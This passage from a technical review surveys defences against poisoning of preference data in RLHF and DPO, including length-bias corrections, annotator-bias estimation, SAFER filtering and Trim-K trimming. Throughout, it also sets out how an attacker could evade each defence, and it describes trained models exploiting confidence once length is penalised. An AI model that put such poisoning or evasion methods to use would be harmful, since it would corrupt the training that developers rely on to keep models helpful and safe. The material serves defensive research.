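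Discarding high-loss pairs works poorly against RankPoison, which flips the labels of pairs with similar scores. If the scores differ by 0.3, the flipped label has a loss of 0.85, barely above the 0.69 for tied scores. An honest label has a loss of 4.02 if the model scores the rejected response 4 points higher, so the filter discards it first.

Another option is to discard pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often at every length gap. Singhal and colleagues found that this removed the length correlation in two of three ordinary datasets. Nobody seems to have tried it on poisoned data. Checking only the overall length preference could mislead there, because RankPoison cancelled the reward model's preference for shorter answers, which makes the poisoned model look more neutral than the clean one. Checking each length gap separately should work better, because RankPoison flips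 the pairs with the largest gaps. An attacker could spread the flips over all gaps, but this would probably lengthen the model's answers less.

Developers can also look for annotators with unusual preferences. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) estimated a separate bias for each annotator while training the language model. In a test with 60 simulated annotators who favoured answers signed with certain kinds of names, the estimates correlated at 0.95 or more with the planted biases. The researchers suggest using such estimates to flag biased annotators during labelling.

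Estimating each annotator's length bias from their votes should expose someone who always picks the longer answer. It is much less likely to catch someone who judges 100 pairs with a clear length difference and switches five choices to the longer answer. If that person would otherwise have picked the longer answer half the time, the switches move the estimated bias by 0.2, about one standard error. The method also can't detect flips that a training platform spreads evenly over everyone's labels, because votes show only how annotators differ from one another.

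A filter can also score preference pairs by their content. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) inspected a reward model with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. With GPT-4o's help, they identified 32 features related to safety, including one that responds to explicit or discriminatory material. They then scored each pair by how much more strongly the chosen answer activated the safe features than the rejected answer did, and how much less strongly it activated the unsafe ones, per token.

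Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised a small reward model's safety score from 92.30 to 94.20 and a larger one's from 94.86 to 96.46. Removing 4% at random gave 92.97 for the smaller model and 94.32 for the larger. These gains came from cleaning ordinary data. An attacker can use the same scores to choose which pairs to corrupt. When Shi and colleagues flipped the 5% of pairs with the highest scores, the smaller model's safety score fell to 71.76, while its chat score rose slightly, from 89.39 to 91.34.

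SAFER has so far covered only safety. If RankPoison flips the preference between a short refusal and a wordy one, the two responses should have nearly the same safety features, so the filter would be unlikely to remove the pair. Shi and colleagues plan to extend the method to helpfulness, and a developer could also try it with features for repetition or padding.

### Correcting the reward

The simplest correction leaves the labels alone and subtracts a penalty for each token, replacing the reward $r(x,y)$ with

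$$r(x,y) - \omega\,\ell(y),$$

where $\ell(y)$ is the answer's length and $\omega$ sets the strength of the penalty. The developer has to choose $\omega$, and the same value may be too weak for one reward model and too strong for another.

Other methods estimate the effect of length from the data. Huang and colleagues, for example, fit a smooth curve of reward against length and subtract it. Lamparth and colleagues tested this method on five reward models. Across a mixed set of chat prompts, it reduced the average absolute correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But when they compared answers to the same prompt, the comparison that matters in training, all four newer models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three had a stronger length bias than before.

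ODIN, a method from 2024, trains a reward model to produce two scores, one that absorbs the effect of length and one meant for quality, so that the language model can be trained on the quality score alone. An attacker might evade this by tying padding to another trait that the quality score still rewards, such as added caveats.

Fein and colleagues instead edit the reward model's internal representation of an answer, a list of numbers $h$ from which it calculates the score. They average these representations over verbose correct answers and over concise ones. The difference between the averages, scaled to size 1, gives a direction $p$ that represents length, and they remove it from every answer:

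$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p.$$

The edit cut the correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07 for the older DeBERTa model. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which had given lower scores to verbose maths answers, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.31, so the edit can correct a bias in either direction. Average accuracy across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The researchers also had the reward models choose the best of 64 answers to each prompt. The average absolute correlation within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on chat prompts. On maths problems it fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the chosen answers were correct slightly more often. The chat test used a new length direction built from chat answers, so one direction may not suit every kind of prompt.

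This approach may have an advantage against label flips, because the developer supplies the examples that define the length direction, and an attacker who only flips preference labels can't change them. But a poisoned reward model might also reward padding through other directions, and Fein and colleagues tested only natural biases. With DPO, there is no separate reward model to edit.

### When the bias moves elsewhere

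Correcting one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Features such as length, confidence and flattery are correlated with one another, and each carries some information about quality. If a correction stops a language model from raising its reward through length, training may push it to exploit another of these features.

In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B was trained with a reward model and a length penalty. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

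One likely reason is that expressions of doubt add words. Reward models already penalize them. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". A length penalty strengthens the language model's incentive to leave out the doubt.

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by whether true quality improved and whether another unwanted feature changed. They prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can determine this classification, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test answers fixed and changes only the starting language model. With one starting model the correction works, with another it works but also shifts a second bias, with a third it only replaces one bias with another, and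 with a fourth it overcorrects.

The way to test a corrected reward is to train a language model against it, or use it to select answers, and then measure the results for true quality and for features other than the one corrected. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two different starting models. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. An attacker who expects a length penalty could, in principle, poison the data to favour overconfidence and let the penalty add to the effect.

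### Correcting length inside DPO

In DPO, a length correction has to go into the loss. With $d$ again standing for the gap between DPO's scores for the chosen and rejected answers, R-DPO, a length-regularised version of DPO, minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(d + \omega[\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)]\big)\big].$$

The added term attributes part of the preference for a longer answer to its length, so the model learns less from pairs where the chosen answer is longer and more from pairs where it is shorter.

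Bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), the method of Ferrara and colleagues, learns the size of the correction during training. It replaces the length term with

$$\theta_k\,(\delta_w - \delta_l),$$

where $\theta_k$ is the estimated bias of annotator $k$, and $\delta$ is 1 for an answer at least 1.5 times as long as the other and 0 otherwise. A simpler version uses a single $\theta$ for everyone.

The researchers compared the methods on MultiPref, a dataset with 30,847 judgements by 227 real annotators. They also tested SamPO, which compares equal numbers of tokens from the two answers. The "gap" below is how much better a trained model predicts the annotators' choices when one answer is clearly longer than when the two are similar in length. A positive gap suggests a bias towards long answers, and a negative gap suggests a bias towards short ones.

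| Method | Mean tokens, 0.5B model | Gap, 0.5B model | Mean tokens, 8B model | Gap, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| BA-DPO, single bias | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |
| R-DPO, $\omega$ = 0.005 | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |

R-DPO removed most of the length that DPO had added, but its negative gaps suggest that it overcorrected. At its published strength of 0.02, answers from the 0.5B model fell to 138 tokens, and the share with Markdown formatting rose from 58% to 70%, which looks like another case of bias substitution. BA-DPO removed only about half of the added length, but its gap was closer to zero.

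Ferrara and colleagues prove that preference labels alone can't show how much of the preference for length is bias. If every annotator favours longer answers, the labels look the same whether length is valuable or all the annotators are equally biased. By default, BA-DPO treats the shared preference as bias and keeps the starting model's tendency on length. A developer who wants a different length has to set a target.

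### Training that tolerates wrong labels

Some methods try to make training less sensitive to wrong labels of any kind. Kusaka and colleagues note that earlier experiments found existing defences gave only limited protection against label flips. One reason is that many of these methods assume random mistakes. Robust DPO (rDPO), for example, assumes that each label is wrong with the same probability $\varepsilon$. If $L$ is the ordinary loss for a pair and $L'$ the loss with its labels swapped, it minimises

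$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L - \varepsilon L'}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

This loss equals the loss on clean labels when averaged over random labeling mistakes. But if an attacker flips the label on every pair that contains a trigger, the error rate is 100% on those pairs and zero elsewhere, so the mistakes don't average out.

Fu and colleagues compared rDPO and three other methods with DPO in POISONBENCH. They poisoned HH-RLHF to make Llama-2-7B either less helpful or less harmless when the trigger appeared. The table gives changes on a 100-point scale.

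| Training method | Helpfulness lost with trigger | Helpfulness change without trigger | Harmlessness lost with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.2 | 12.3 | 22.7 |
| rDPO | 37.7 | 8.9 | 19.4 |
| IPO | 29.5 | 21.4 | 15.9 |
| SimPO | 32.9 | 8.5 | 22.2 |
| SLiC-HF | 37.3 | 9.0 | 19.6 |

The attack on helpfulness worked as well against rDPO as against DPO. IPO resisted it best when the trigger was present. IPO trains the model toward a fixed gap between the two answers instead of always pushing them further apart, and Fu and colleagues suspect that it resists the attack partly because it overfits less. But without the trigger, helpfulness under IPO changed by 21 points, the most of any method. The poison may have been affecting ordinary prompts too, but this can't be confirmed because the measure doesn't show whether helpfulness rose or fell.

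*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* takes deliberate flips as its starting point. Its main method, Trim-K, uses the fact that a flip shifts the gradient by a fixed amount in a log-linear model. Each pair gets a score equal to the size of that shift,

$$s_i = \beta\,\big\|\psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l)\big\|,$$

which is the same whether or not someone has flipped the label. The developer assumes an upper limit of $K$ flips and removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores, without trying to work out which labels are wrong. If $N$ is the original number of pairs and $\delta$ the highest remaining score, $K$ flips can then shift the average gradient by at most $K\delta/(N-K)$, plus an error from the clean pairs lost. A softer version gives the highest-scoring pairs less weight instead of removing them.

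The main experiment on Trim-K flipped 48,000 of 160,000 labels (30%) and measured how far each trained model ended up from a clean one. When the attacker flipped high-scoring pairs, Trim-K reduced this distance from 0.155 to 0.018. This is the most favourable case for Trim-K, because those are the kind of pairs it removes. The other attack, from *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, steered the model towards a chosen target. Under that attack, training on all the data gave a distance of 0.1296, and trimming with the same penalty on large changes reduced it by only 9%, to 0.1176.

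Trimming can do more harm than the attack when the attacker flips fewer labels. Trimming helped most clearly at poisoning ratios of 20% to 30%, far above RankPoison's 5%. An attacker who knows the rule could also flip pairs just below the cutoff. The guarantee fails if the developer sets $K$ too low, and it applies only to log-linear models.

### One method for three problems

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, combine a defence against wrong labels with a length penalty. They also address over-optimization, in which a model learns to write answers that score well but are poor. Their objective is

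$$\min_{r,\,\xi}\,\max_{\pi}\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_w)-r(x_i,y_l)+\xi_i\big) + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i|\xi_i| + \eta\,V(\pi,r).$$

The number $\xi_i$ is an estimate of how far noise pushed label $i$ towards the recorded choice. The penalty $\lambda$ keeps most of these estimates at zero, so the method treats only a few labels as corrupted. The last term is

$$V(\pi,r) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r - \omega\ell\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[r - \omega\ell\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big],$$

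which compares the trained model's answers with those of a baseline that represents the data, after a length penalty. Because the reward $r$ has to keep this term small, the method avoids giving high rewards to answers unlike any in the data.

When $\lambda$ is below 1, the noise term $\xi_i$, set to its best value, limits any one label's influence on the scores to $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, if the reward model scores the response labelled as better 4 points below the other, the label's influence falls from 0.98 to 0.5. If the gap is only 0.3, which is typical of the flips that RankPoison's filter selects, the influence falls only from 0.57 to 0.5. This defence therefore has the same weakness as removing high-loss pairs, because it acts mainly on labels that look clearly wrong.

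Chen and colleagues derive a version for DPO that needs no reward model and prove it equivalent. They also prove that, even with corrupted labels, its error shrinks with more data at the best rate known for clean data without a length penalty. That rate can't hold for every attack, because if someone flips a fixed share of labels in favour of length, the number of flips grows in proportion to the dataset, and they can look just like a real preference for longer answers.

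### Whether length correction stops a length poison

A length correction reduces length bias whatever its cause, so it should weaken poisoning that favors longer answers without a trigger. How much it helps depends partly on whether it adapts to the data. In the earlier calculation for WebGPT, flipping 5% of the labels raised the length term from 0.23 to 0.43. A fixed penalty tuned to the clean data would leave about 0.2 of this. With $\beta = 0.1$, the longer answer would still be about eight times as likely as the shorter one. A correction estimated from the poisoned data could cancel the whole term, although in practice BA-DPO removed only half of the natural lengthening.

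BA-DPO may also correct answers to the wrong length. By default, it is designed to preserve the starting model's tendency towards longer or shorter answers, whereas RankPoison's clean labels favoured short ones. If clean training would have made answers shorter than the starting model's, even a perfect correction would leave them longer than clean training would have.

BA-DPO ignores length differences below its threshold of 1.5, so an attacker who knows the rule could favour answers 1.4 times as long. The attacker could also poison only the questions that begin with "How". A single correction for all prompts would then be too weak for those questions and too strong for the rest.

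No published experiment shows whether these corrections would stop RankPoison. The evidence for each countermeasure comes from different problems.

| Countermeasure | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Removing high-loss pairs | A deliberate length attack (RankPoison) |
| Balancing pairs, length penalties, reward calibration, removing a length direction, R-DPO, SamPO | Natural length bias |
| BA-DPO | Natural length bias, and simulated annotators biased towards certain names |
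| SAFER | Ordinary safety data |
| rDPO, IPO, SimPO, SLiC-HF | Triggered attacks on helpfulness and harmlessness |
| Trim-K | Random and deliberate flips, mostly in log-linear models |
| Chen and colleagues' noise term | A proof for corrupted labels |

### Worse answers of the same length

Length correction does nothing against an attacker who makes answers worse without changing their length. If the two answers in a pair are equally long, the extra terms in R-DPO and BA-DPO are zero, and the loss reduces to DPO's. A length penalty likewise lowers both rewards by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change. None of these corrections would catch the insecure code with `verify=False`, for example.

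R-DPO's length correction can even help an attacker who rewards answers that are both shorter and worse. In POISONBENCH's helpfulness attack on UltraFeedback, the newly chosen answers averaged 67 words shorter, or roughly 90 tokens. With $\omega = 0.005$, R-DPO's length term for such a pair would be about −0.45. At the start of training, the pair's weight in the training update would be 0.61 instead of 0.5, because R-DPO counts a short answer's win over a longer one as stronger evidence of quality. Fu and colleagues did not test R-DPO, but they did test SimPO, which also adjusts for length, by averaging an answer's score over its tokens. In their HH-RLHF experiment with SimPO, the trigger still lowered helpfulness by 33 points.
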